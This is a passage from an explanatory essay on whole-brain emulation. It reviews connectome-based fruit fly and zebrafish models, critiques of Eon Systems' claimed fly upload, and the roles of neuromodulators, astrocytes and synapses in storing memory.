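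Reflexes may be especially easy for these models to predict. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a mathematical analysis, also based on the connectome, in which activity in the fly's brain divides into small, independent groups of neurons, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If living brains behave this way, a model could get the taste circuit right while being wrong about most of the brain. Only experiments that disturb real neurons can confirm the analysis. Each of Shiu and colleagues' simulations lasted one second, and the model had no hunger, learning or other internal state that could change its response.

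### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

Shiu's model treats all neurons as alike. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, allowed cell types to differ and used machine learning to find the differences. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eye. The fly's eye is a regular grid, so the researchers worked out the connections of a typical column of cells and repeated them across 721 columns. Most neurons in the early visual system don't spike, so the model uses smoothly varying voltages:

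τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + Σ_j a·s·N_ij·max(0, V_j)

Here N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and s is their sign; both stay fixed. The term max(0, V_j) means that a neuron sends nothing until its voltage passes a threshold, and then sends more as the voltage rises. The unknowns are the time constant τ and resting voltage V_rest of each cell type, and the strength a of one synapse between each pair of connected types. This leaves 734 numbers to find for a network with about 1.5 million connections.

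To find them, Lappalainen and colleagues fed film clips to the model's light-sensing cells and adjusted the 734 numbers until the network could estimate how things in the clips were moving. A small second network read the estimates from the neurons' activity. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, and this second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly network had to make that comparison. The researchers trained the model without recordings of neural activity.

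They then compared the trained networks with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer, and the median prediction was correct for all 32. The networks also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, with T4 responding to bright edges and T5 to dark ones. Some details were wrong; for example, the best group of networks predicted that the cell type Tm4 would respond to a brief flash in the opposite way from the real cell.

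The researchers also removed information from the model to see which predictions would fail. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 parameters, the network predicted responses to brightness well but responses to motion poorly. A network that was given only which cells were connected, and had to learn the synapse counts, correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells were sensitive to direction, but not which direction each preferred. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and those of T5 into another, did not worsen the predictions. But merging all the excitatory types into one type and all the inhibitory types into another made the predictions about as poor as those from random parameters.

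This method requires knowing what the circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues could choose a suitable task because neuroscientists had studied motion detection in flies for decades. Choosing one for most regions of the human brain would be much harder. As in the mouse cortex models, the fitted numbers may also compensate for things the model leaves out, such as electrical synapses and neuromodulators.

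### Same wiring, different activity

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with identical wiring. In a living fly, T4c cells respond to upward motion. In the trained networks, T4c preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The three groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the worst group was only about 1% worse than the best. The networks that preferred downward motion also reversed the responses of two cell types that send input to T4c. An experimenter who recorded only T4c could therefore discard the wrong networks and also learn how the other two types behave.

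Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem mathematically in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises this kind of theoretical work as showing that a fixed wiring diagram allows many different patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which pattern is real.

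A group of neurons that excite one another shows how this can happen. Let r be their shared firing rate, N the number of synapses each receives from the group, and k the unknown strength of one synapse. If nothing else drives them,

τ dr/dt = −r + kNr

and their activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − kN). Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and N is 100. If k is 0.005, the time constant is 40 milliseconds. If k is 0.0099, it is two seconds. If k is 0.0101, the activity doesn't fade at all but grows. The connectome supplies N and is the same in all three cases. But a recording of how quickly activity fades in just one of the neurons would reveal k, and with it the behaviour of the whole group.

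In larval zebrafish, this kind of lasting activity occurs in hindbrain neurons, which stay active after an eye movement to hold the eyes in their new position. Ashwin Vishwanathan, Sebastian Seung and colleagues mapped the wiring in this region and reported in 2024 that a network model built from the map correctly predicted how the neurons represent eye position, as measured in recordings from fish. So the approach can work in a vertebrate too, at least for a circuit whose function researchers already understand.

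Other researchers have set up benchmarks for predicting activity on a larger scale. ZAPBench, released in 2025, tests how well models predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish from those neurons' recent activity. The team is also mapping the same fish's wiring, which should eventually show how much a connectome improves the predictions. *BrainWideBench* includes a similar task for recordings from many brain regions.

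A model can do well on this kind of test without copying the brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a deep neural network that Wang and colleagues trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos, and its simulated neurons had the same preferences for orientation and position as the real ones. But its internal connections came from training, so it is a simulation of the cortex and not an emulation.

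### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a startup that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards pieces of banana, stopping to clean itself and then eating. The video also showed a display of flickering neurons. A few days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. By then Philip Shiu, the first author of the 2024 brain model, was working at Eon.

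Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in particular sensory neurons. For example, sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The brain model calculates how the rest of the brain responds. The software then reads the activity of a few output neurons and uses it to direct the body for another 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

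Eon's engineers chose the output neurons based on earlier experiments. DNa01 and DNa02 steer the body, and oDN1 sets its forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The engineers also set by hand how strongly each chosen neuron affects the body.

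These signals go to controllers already trained to imitate the movements of real flies, so oDN1 activity triggers forward walking and the controller generates the steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay on the demonstration, notes that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord do the controller's job, and that Eon simulated none of them. Eon also connected Lappalainen's visual model to the brain, but called the model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

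The essay argues that a few lines of ordinary code could have produced much the same video by making the virtual fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the body's controllers already handle balance and walking, so they can turn noisy or badly timed signals from a brain model into normal-looking steps. The foundation, which itself works on brain emulation, wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with a living brain's instead of checking whether the virtual animal reaches its food.

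Andregg replied, in comments to The Verge, that uploading comes in levels. But according to the essay, that would make Shiu's model a partial upload even before Eon used it, along with any other brain model based on anatomy. Eon's fly doesn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation, because its neurons have only one compartment and its connections never change.

Eon's own description is much more cautious than Andregg's announcement. Eon lists hunger, hormones, learning and most of the fly's behaviours as largely missing, and says the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The announcement, as reposted in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, also overstated the accuracy of Shiu's model. It gave a figure of 95%, which matches the test of 106 cell types, but accuracy across all the predictions was 91%.

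The demonstration adds little evidence about the brain model. Shiu and colleagues had already tested its feeding and grooming circuits without a body. Eon added a loop in which the fly's movements affect what it senses next, which is necessary for studying behaviour that unfolds over time. But the company's account includes no comparison with the movements or neural activity of living flies in the same situations, so readers can't tell whether the brain model responds correctly to this feedback.

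### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A team at the University of Washington, including Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill, showed that a lifelike virtual animal can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they used a model of the worm's nervous system to control a simulated fly's body. According to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, they began the project in December, before Eon released its video. Brunton had already seen several grant applications for similar virtual animals.

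The team built a network from the worm's connectome and kept its connection strengths fixed. Sensors in the virtual fly's body sent signals about its joints to the worm's sensory neurons through randomly chosen connections. A separate artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The team trained only this second network, using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that here rewarded movements matching those of real flies. After training, the virtual fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs.

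The team concluded that realistic behaviour doesn't show that a model is biologically realistic. They suggested that a network with random connections would have worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the trained part. Three reviewers for the journal *eLife* welcomed the warning but found gaps in the evidence. One pointed out that the team hadn't tested the suggestion by trying a random network or shuffling the worm's connections.

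Two reviewers also doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl and flies walk with rhythmic movements, so the worm's network might have supplied a useful rhythm. If so, the method might fail for behaviour that needs something more specific than a rhythm, such as navigating by sight. One reviewer asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't built it that way.

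Eon read signals from neurons known to affect walking, steering or feeding in real flies, whereas the University of Washington team trained a network to use whatever the worm's neurons did. In both cases, a trained component produces the detailed leg movements, so we can learn little about the brain model from the quality of the walking. Shiu and colleagues' original tests avoid this problem because they read the model's output from MN9, the neuron that lifts a real fly's proboscis, with no trained network in between.

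### Maps that include the nerve cord

Two connectomes published in 2026 cover the part of the nervous system that Eon replaced with controllers. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*, the first maps the brain and nerve cord of one adult fly together; laboratories at Harvard Medical School and Princeton led the work, which appeared in *Nature* on 8 June. The second, published in *Cell* on 3 September, maps more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that researchers can now compare it with the earlier map of a female brain to look for why males and females mate and fight differently.

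*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, also from the Harvard and Princeton team, reports that the strongest influences on a fly's motor neurons come mainly from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. A leg's movements, for instance, depend heavily on signals from that leg. A brain-only model leaves out most of these local loops, so a modeller who wants walking to arise from the wiring has to include the nerve cord.

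Soon after the male connectome came out, people online posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, trading cryptocurrency and controlling a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most didn't run a complete loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one demonstration, in which a fly appears to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the system was overtrained on a single track and didn't work on others. The system also made little use of what the fly could see. In other projects, people trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or changed the strengths of the connectome's own synapses until the system did what they wanted.

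Mineault still thinks the new maps could greatly improve simulations, because a modeller can now follow signals from the brain through the nerve cord towards the muscles. But he considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. As with the worm, modellers still have to guess or fit the values that a connectome leaves out.

### Checking whether the wiring matters

The simplest way to test whether a result depends on the wiring is to scramble the wiring and rerun the model. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all simulations before the shuffle. This is good evidence that the real pattern matters, but shuffling also changes the total input each neuron receives, which could explain part of the failure.

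A more careful shuffle swaps connections in pairs. If A connects to B and C connects to D, the modeller connects A to D and C to B. Each neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, so any change in the result must come from which neurons are joined. According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), the overall response of a model of the fly larva's brain depends on the number and strength of each neuron's connections, while the way the model routes inputs depends on the exact wiring.

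If part of the system is trained, the modeller has to retrain it after each shuffle. If the University of Washington team had scrambled the worm's connections and kept the old leg controller, the fly would probably have fallen over, but only because the controller had been trained on different signals. If the fly walked just as well with a newly trained controller, the worm's wiring would have contributed nothing specific. If walking got worse or took much longer to learn, the reviewers who suspected a useful rhythm would have some support.

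Tests should also use situations that the model's builders didn't use for training or tuning, preferably ones where a simple rule gives the wrong answer. Eon's fly, for example, could encounter sugar mixed with something bitter. A script that feeds whenever it detects sugar would eat, but Shiu's brain model predicts that a strong bitter signal would stop the fly from feeding, as it does in real flies. Adding an Ir94e signal to weak sugar and then to strong sugar would be a harder test, because the correct response changes with the sugar concentration. The Beat Saber fly failed a much easier test of this kind when its creator changed the track.

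Silencing or activating neurons can reveal errors in a model that don't show up in normal behaviour. Two models might both predict that a fly will groom when dust lands on its antennae, but make different predictions about what happens when one inhibitory neuron is switched off. A good first test would be to silence the three neurons that seem to stop JO-F from activating aBN1, since Shiu's model predicts that JO-F would then activate it. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* provides evidence that such tests can distinguish between models. In simulated data and in recordings from mice, adding some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved predictions of what would happen when experimenters disturbed the circuit.

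Recordings from inside the brain are also necessary, because models that perform almost equally well can work differently, as Lappalainen's 50 networks did. For a virtual fly, Carboncopies suggests checking the internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity shifts as the fly turns. Shiu and colleagues note that an earlier integrate-and-fire model reproduced this activity. Researchers could record the ring in a walking fly, put the virtual fly through the same turns and compare the activity in both, provided they hadn't fitted the model to those recordings.

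Shiu's and Lappalainen's models have passed several of these tests, but only for a few reflexes and one visual task. Nobody has yet tested a whole virtual fly on all of them. The nerve-cord maps make walking a natural next case, because a modeller could simulate signals travelling through the real wiring to the motor neurons and see whether a stepping rhythm appears without a trained controller. To turn that rhythm into movement, the modeller would also need to know which muscle each motor neuron drives and with how much force, which researchers have only partly worked out.

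## What do chemical signals outside the synapse add?

Shiu's model of the fly brain does not simulate hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way every time. A living fly's response depends on when it last ate, and chemicals that spread beyond the synapse cause many such changes. The strongest argument against a model built from wiring alone is that the same wiring can produce different behaviours, depending on which of these chemicals are present. Cornelia Bargmann calls wiring diagrams "incomplete" for this reason in *Beyond the connectome* (2012).

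In the middle of the 20th century, many biologists hoped that a map of a simple nervous system, combined with electrical recordings, would explain how that system controls behaviour. According to *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*, progress was slow largely because so many peptides and other modulators affect the neurons and synapses, and researchers have to work out the effects of each one.

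### One circuit, two rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion, the small cluster of neurons that drives a crab's stomach, is the best-studied example. It produces two rhythms. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, the pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters food, repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm, which chews it, repeats every 5 to 15 seconds. Three electrically coupled neurons set the pace of the pyloric rhythm. Each time they fire a burst, they inhibit two other groups of neurons, which can fire only once the inhibition wears off.

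Bargmann and Marder (2013) explain in *From the connectome to brain function* that the ganglion's pyloric rhythm runs continuously, while its gastric mill rhythm starts only when sensory neurons activate inputs that release modulators into the ganglion. The wiring diagram shows no clear boundary between the circuits for the two rhythms, and many of the neurons switch from one rhythm to the other, though neuroscientists usually treat the ganglion as two circuits.

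Cells release a modulator such as dopamine near a synapse or into the blood, and it diffuses to other cells, including some that have no synapse with the cell that released it. It binds to a metabotropic receptor on a neuron and sets off a chain of reactions inside the cell. These reactions alter ion channels or the machinery that releases neurotransmitter, and the effects can last for seconds, minutes or hours.

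The review *Dopamine* lists at least four ionic currents that dopamine changes in this circuit, along with the strength of synapses and the part of the axon where spikes begin. One of the four is the A-current, a potassium current that switches on as a neuron recovers from inhibition and briefly holds its voltage down. Suppose inhibition has held a neuron at voltage V₀. When the inhibition ends, the voltage heads towards a new level V∞ with a time constant τ, and reaches the threshold V_θ after

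t = τ ln[(V∞ − V₀)/(V∞ − V_θ)]

If V₀ is −70 millivolts, V_θ is −50, V∞ is −40 and τ is 100 milliseconds, the neuron fires after 110 milliseconds. If dopamine weakens the A-current so that the voltage heads towards −30 instead, the neuron fires after 69 milliseconds. Another neuron that takes 90 milliseconds to recover now fires second instead of first, so the muscles contract in a different order even though the wiring is the same.

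Synapses can change just as much. Bargmann and Marder report that modulators can affect every neuron and every synapse in the ganglion. Some synapses on the map have no effect under some chemical conditions and a strong effect under others. Modulators can also make some neurons that normally fire steadily fire in bursts.

The same change in rhythm can also have several causes. Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder (2013) simulated five neurons, with a hub neuron connected to two pairs. The neurons in each pair inhibited each other, one pair in a fast rhythm and the other in a slow rhythm. The researchers could switch the hub from one rhythm to the other by changing the electrical synapses, the chemical synapses onto the hub, or the inhibition within each pair.

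Other animals have circuits like this. In the worm, several sensory neurons connect to a hub neuron, RMG, through gap junctions, and this route makes worms gather. The same sensory neurons have ordinary synapses that can drive other behaviour, including avoidance. The neuropeptide receptor NPR-1 can suppress the gap-junction route without disabling the synapses. In the vertebrate retina, cells release dopamine around dawn, which closes gap junctions and switches the circuit from night to day vision.

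These cases rule out a model whose synapses and neurons have fixed properties, but they don't show that a model must include the molecules that change those properties. Gutierrez and colleagues' simulation contained no dopamine or other modulator, yet it switched rhythms when they changed a few conductances.

### Glial cells that stop a fish from swimming

Modulators also act on astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches surround synapses. A young zebrafish swims along with a moving scene, which keeps it from drifting away in a stream. Researchers can hold the fish in gel with its tail free, project moving stripes beneath it, and control whether its tail movements appear to carry it forward. When they no longer do, the fish first swims harder and then gives up for tens of seconds.

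*Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019), by Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues, traced this behaviour to glial cells. Failed swims activate neurons that release noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), which raises calcium levels in radial astrocytes, the fish counterpart of mammalian astrocytes. Calcium builds up over repeated failures until the astrocytes activate neurons that suppress swimming. Janelia, the research campus where the team worked, reports that normal fish rarely paused, whereas fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time not swimming.

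The 2019 study did not establish how the astrocytes influenced the neurons. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found that the astrocytes release ATP, a molecule better known for carrying energy inside cells. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP to adenosine, which activates the swim-suppressing neurons. The researchers tested this sequence by interfering with different steps.

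| What the researchers did | Step affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked one type of noradrenaline receptor | Astrocytes' response to noradrenaline | Fish still struggled, but gave up less |
| Added a protein that pumps calcium out of astrocytes | Rise in astrocyte calcium | Less ATP and shorter pauses |
| Released extra ATP with a flash of light | Amount of ATP | Fish gave up sooner |
| Blocked an enzyme outside the cells | Conversion of ATP to adenosine | Fish gave up less |
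| Gave the fish caffeine | Neurons' response to adenosine | Fish gave up less, but struggled as often |

The researchers also activated astrocytes directly while a drug prevented neurons from firing. ATP still rose, so neurons are unlikely to have been the source. The initial burst of effort depends on a different type of noradrenaline receptor, and blocking that type weakened the struggle. Noradrenaline therefore first increases swimming and then, through the astrocytes, stops it.

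Caffeine does more than block adenosine receptors, but a drug aimed at one type of adenosine receptor also made fish give up less. Caffeine reduced the activity of the swim-suppressing neurons but didn't eliminate it, so either it didn't block all the receptors or another signal also reaches those neurons.

A companion study found a similar chain in mice. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied noradrenaline to slices of hippocampus, which made excitatory synapses less likely to release neurotransmitter. The effect was unchanged when they deleted the relevant noradrenaline receptor from neurons, but it disappeared when they deleted the receptor from astrocytes, blocked adenosine receptors, or destroyed the adenosine with an enzyme.

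The researchers conclude that noradrenaline weakens these synapses entirely through astrocytes. However, when they reduced the astrocytes' calcium response by 75%, about a fifth of noradrenaline's effect on synapses remained. They attribute this to the remaining calcium, but acknowledge that astrocytes might account for only 70 to 80% of the effect and that noradrenaline might produce the rest by acting directly on neurons. The deletion experiments support the first explanation.

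According to *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function*, the most convincing evidence for such claims comes from experiments that record astrocyte calcium in a behaving animal, reduce it by deleting a signalling gene from astrocytes alone, and measure the effect on the circuit or behaviour. The fish study recorded calcium during behaviour and reduced it in astrocytes alone, but by adding a pump rather than deleting a gene. The mouse study deleted a gene from astrocytes, but it used slices, so it could not measure behaviour. Together they make a good case, and studies of fly larvae provide further support. *More Than Mortar* describes how octopamine and tyramine, the fly's equivalents of noradrenaline, activate astrocytes that then inhibit dopamine neurons, which larvae need for normal responses to odours and sudden touch.

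Wahis and Holt (2021) write in *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* that most earlier studies assumed noradrenaline acts directly on neurons. A modeller who shared that assumption could still have measured how much noradrenaline weakens a synapse and put the right number in a model without astrocytes. The model would have reproduced noradrenaline's effect on the synapse but failed when someone added caffeine, because it did not represent adenosine.

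### Electric fields and gases

Neurons can also affect one another through electric fields, without releasing a modulator. The currents that flow in and out of a neuron create a weak field, which slightly shifts the voltage of its neighbours. Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues measured this effect in slices of rat cortex in 2011. The fields shifted the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, far too little to make a resting neuron fire. But they could affect the timing of spikes in neurons already firing, especially if the fields changed slowly, at fewer than eight cycles a second.

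A modeller can add this effect without adding any chemistry. In tissue with electrical conductivity σ, the voltage outside the cells at a given point is approximately

φ = (1/4πσ) Σ I_n/d_n

where I_n is the current leaving the nth piece of membrane and d_n is its distance from the point. A compartment model already calculates these currents. A point neuron can't produce the field, because all its currents enter and leave at the same place and cancel.

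Some neurons also make nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and affects nearby cells whether or not a synapse connects them. Catherine Hall and John Garthwaite estimated in 2009 that its normal concentration in the brain is between about 0.1 and 5 nanomolar. At one nanomolar, a cubic micrometre of tissue contains 0.6 molecules on average, so only an average over a larger volume or a longer time could be a reliable signal. A model could represent that average as one more concentration that spreads and fades.

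### Does the power of drugs mean that molecules matter?

A tenth of a milligram of LSD can alter a person's perception for hours. In Lefton and colleagues' experiments, the drug silodosin stopped noradrenaline from weakening synapses at a concentration of 50 nanomolar, or about one drug molecule per billion water molecules. If such small amounts of a chemical can change how a brain works, it seems a simulation without molecules must miss something important.

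Drugs do show that thought depends on the brain's chemical state, and a model that can't represent that state will be wrong whenever it changes. But even at a concentration of only 50 nanomolar, a cubic millimetre of tissue contains about 30 billion molecules of silodosin. The drug works at low concentrations because it binds tightly to its receptor, and its effect doesn't depend on where any particular molecule goes.

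For many drugs, pharmacologists can describe the average effect with a formula such as

effect = E_max · C/(C + K)

where C is the concentration, E_max is the largest possible effect and K is the concentration that produces half of it. A drug with a small K works in tiny doses. The formula requires one concentration and two fitted numbers, so a drug that changes someone's thinking profoundly may need only a small addition to the model.

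The average is less reliable in a very small space. A cubic micrometre, roughly the volume around a synapse or two, contains about 30 molecules at this concentration, and that number would typically vary by 18% by chance. But each receptor meets many molecules over a few seconds, which smooths out much of the variation. As with ion channels, a modeller could represent the rest with random noise.

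### Replacing the chemistry with a few variables

Slow chemicals that spread widely are good candidates for this kind of summary. Let c_k be the concentration of modulator k in a region. A simple model might be

τ_k dc_k/dt = −c_k + r_k

g_i = g_i⁰ [1 + Σ_k s_ik c_k/(c_k + K_ik)]

In the first equation, the modulator fades unless neurons or astrocytes release more of it, at a rate that depends on r_k. The second adjusts a property g_i of the neuron, such as an ion channel's conductance or the strength of a synapse, from its normal value g_i⁰. The sensitivity s_ik is positive if the modulator increases that property and negative if it decreases it. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of simulation detail includes modulation states at the electrophysiology level, so a model like this would be much less detailed than one that tracks proteins or single molecules.

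The zebrafish that gives up shows how little may be needed. Let n be 1 when swimming fails and 0 when it works, and let a be the amount of adenosine. Suppose

swimming drive = 1 + 0.5n − 2a

and a rises towards 1 with a time constant of five seconds during failure. When swimming first fails, the drive jumps from 1 to 1.5. It falls back to 1 after 1.4 seconds and reaches zero after 6.9 seconds, when the fish stops. If n then returns to 0 and adenosine fades with a time constant of 50 seconds, the fish stays still for about 20 seconds. The numbers are invented, but one extra variable is enough to produce a burst of effort, a pause and a recovery. The model also predicts what caffeine does, since weakening the effect of a delays the pause and leaves the first burst of effort unchanged.

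The crab circuit provides some evidence that real chemistry can be summarised in this way. Andrew Swensen and Eve Marder reported in 2000 that several peptides activate the same current in its neurons. For that part of the circuit, a modeller could track how strongly the current is activated in each neuron without recording which peptide activated it. The peptides still have different effects on the rhythm because they act on different sets of neurons.

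Several modulators acting together may also make individual differences less important. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that when researchers applied modulators together at medium concentrations, the pyloric rhythm varied less from crab to crab. If human brains behave similarly, a model of human-like thought might work despite errors in some cell properties, as long as it had a realistic mixture of modulators. But testing one modulator at a time could mislead researchers about a brain that contains many.

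### Cheap to run, hard to measure

Variables like these would add little to the computation a model needs. They change slowly, so a computer might update them ten times a second, using ten operations per variable each time. If each neuron needed 100 of them, that would take 10,000 operations a second, or 10 per millisecond, about as many as a simple integrate-and-fire neuron needs. But if each of 8,000 synapses needed ten chemical variables of its own, updating them at the same rate would take 8,000 operations per millisecond, several times as many as a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs.

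Finding the right numbers for the equations would be much harder. A connectome doesn't show which cells a diffusing modulator affects. A modeller would have to know which cells release each modulator, which cells have receptors for it, and what each receptor does. Suppose a brain has 1,000 cell types, each with receptors for ten modulators, and each modulator changes five properties of the cell. The modeller would need 50,000 response curves for single modulators, and more for combinations, since ten modulators can form 45 pairs in each cell type.

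Zanichelli and colleagues say that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides across a whole brain is even harder than recording its electrical activity, and that most models still leave out neuromodulation. The fish experiments show how this might change. Chen and colleagues bred zebrafish with proteins that fluoresce when ATP or adenosine is present, and filmed ATP and astrocyte calcium at the same time across the brain. But young zebrafish are small and transparent, unlike the human brain.

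A modeller copying a particular person may not need the concentrations of these chemicals at the moment of the scan, since they change through the day while the person remains the same. The receptors and release sites matter more, because they determine how the person's brain responds when the concentrations change. A scan would therefore have to record molecules that the finished model might represent only as sensitivities, the s_ik in the equation above.

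### What would defeat the reply

A simulation can use a single concentration of a chemical for each region only if the chemical has much the same effect throughout the region, or if the modeller can predict from cell type how the effect varies. Lefton and colleagues found that noradrenaline raised calcium across nearly all the astrocytes they could see, which fits the use of a single regional value. However, astrocytes also have small calcium events confined to parts of the cell, and one astrocyte can influence around 100,000 synapses. If those local events carried different information to different synapses, a regional average would lose it.

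In a 2025 theory paper, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov explored this possibility by modelling a network that stores patterns and can recall a whole pattern from part of it. In the classic version, developed by John Hopfield, the connections between neurons store the memories, and a network of N neurons can hold about 0.14N random patterns. Kozachkov and colleagues added an astrocyte whose branches surround the synapses and exchange signals with one another. In their model, the number of memories per neuron grows with the size of the network, and the connections between astrocyte branches store some of the information.

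This theory describes how astrocytes could store memories, but it doesn't show that they do so in a living brain. If they do, a model with one astrocyte variable per region would lose memories, and a scan would have to capture the signalling between branches of each astrocyte. The theory wouldn't require simulating individual molecules, though, because it describes each branch with a few numbers.

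Researchers could test how much average concentrations capture by producing the same averages in the same tissue in different ways. They could, for example, apply noradrenaline to a slice of hippocampus or use light to make the tissue's own fibres release it. Lefton and colleagues did both and found that the synapses weakened each time, but they didn't match the concentrations and then compare the circuit's later responses. If the two methods led to responses to identical input that differed by more than the normal variation between trials, the averages would be leaving out something that affects how the circuit responds.

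The next step would be to test whether adding variables improves the predictions. A receptor that has recently been active may respond less, so a variable for recent exposure might explain the difference. Separate concentrations for each cell, or even each synapse, might also explain it. The reply would fail if the predictions kept improving only as researchers added thousands of chemical variables per cell, or if two synapses with the same concentrations and recent history behaved differently because their molecules were arranged differently. In the second case, a modeller would have to represent the arrangement, at least wherever it affected behaviour and lasted long enough to matter.

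## Where is memory kept, and can a model that does not learn think?

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argues in his 2012 book *Connectome* that "you are your connectome". A person's genes stay almost the same for life, but experience changes which of their neurons connect and how strongly. Seung therefore thinks those connections hold a person's memories and much of what makes them different from other people. He suggests testing the idea on HVC, a region of a songbird's brain that may store the bird's song. If he is right, researchers could work out the song from a map of HVC without hearing the bird.

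This theory builds on the mainstream view of memory. Neurons that keep firing may hold a phone number for a few seconds, but most neuroscientists think memories lasting months or years are stored in synapses. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that change synapses on purpose. In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained mice to balance on a rotating rod. The training enlarged some dendritic spines, the small bumps on a dendrite where most excitatory synapses sit. When the researchers used a light-sensitive protein to shrink those spines, the mice lost much of what they had learned.

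A scan of one person's synapses and their strengths would capture all of that person's lasting memories if they are all stored there. It would miss any memories stored elsewhere, even if the resulting model still thought as a human does.

### Memories that survive electrical silence

If lasting memories existed only as ongoing brain activity, stopping that activity would erase them. Surgeons come close to stopping it when they repair the aorta, the body's main artery. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they cool the patient until the brain needs very little oxygen and then stop the blood flow.

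For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to people with mentally demanding jobs who had undergone this kind of arrest. The 29 who replied had gone without blood flow for an average of 27 minutes. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", their average score was 3.01, and the average from relatives and others who knew them was 3.00. Patients who had aortic surgery without the arrest scored about the same. A questionnaire could miss small losses, and 16 of the 45 people contacted didn't reply. But CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a comparison of cognitive scores from before and after surgery that had a similar result. New deficits, including some in memory, appeared in 11 of 29 patients who had the arrest and 13 of 33 who didn't.

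Cooling doesn't always silence the brain completely. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that at 20 °C at least three quarters of patients still have electrical activity that scalp electrodes can detect, and that this activity stops in more than 95% of patients only at about 12.7 °C. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports slow brain waves during circulatory arrest in three of the nine patients with usable recordings. Even so, it's hard to see how a pattern of firing could carry decades of memories through half an hour of such weak activity. A modeller who wants those memories probably doesn't need to know what each neuron was doing at the moment of the scan.

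These operations don't show which physical structure holds the memories, because synapses, proteins and DNA can all survive the cold. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) note in *What are memories made of?* that spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear when the tissue is cold and reappear in the same places when it warms up, which complicates the synaptic view. If this also happens in chilled patients, which nobody has shown, something other than the spines must preserve their positions.

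### How much a synapse can store

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated how precisely a rat's brain sets the strength of a synapse. The researchers searched electron-microscope images of the hippocampus for places where one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in each pair had received the same spikes and belonged to the same receiving neuron, so a plasticity rule that depended on this history should have made them equally strong. The researchers couldn't measure strength in preserved tissue, so they measured the volume of each spine's head, which correlates closely with strength.

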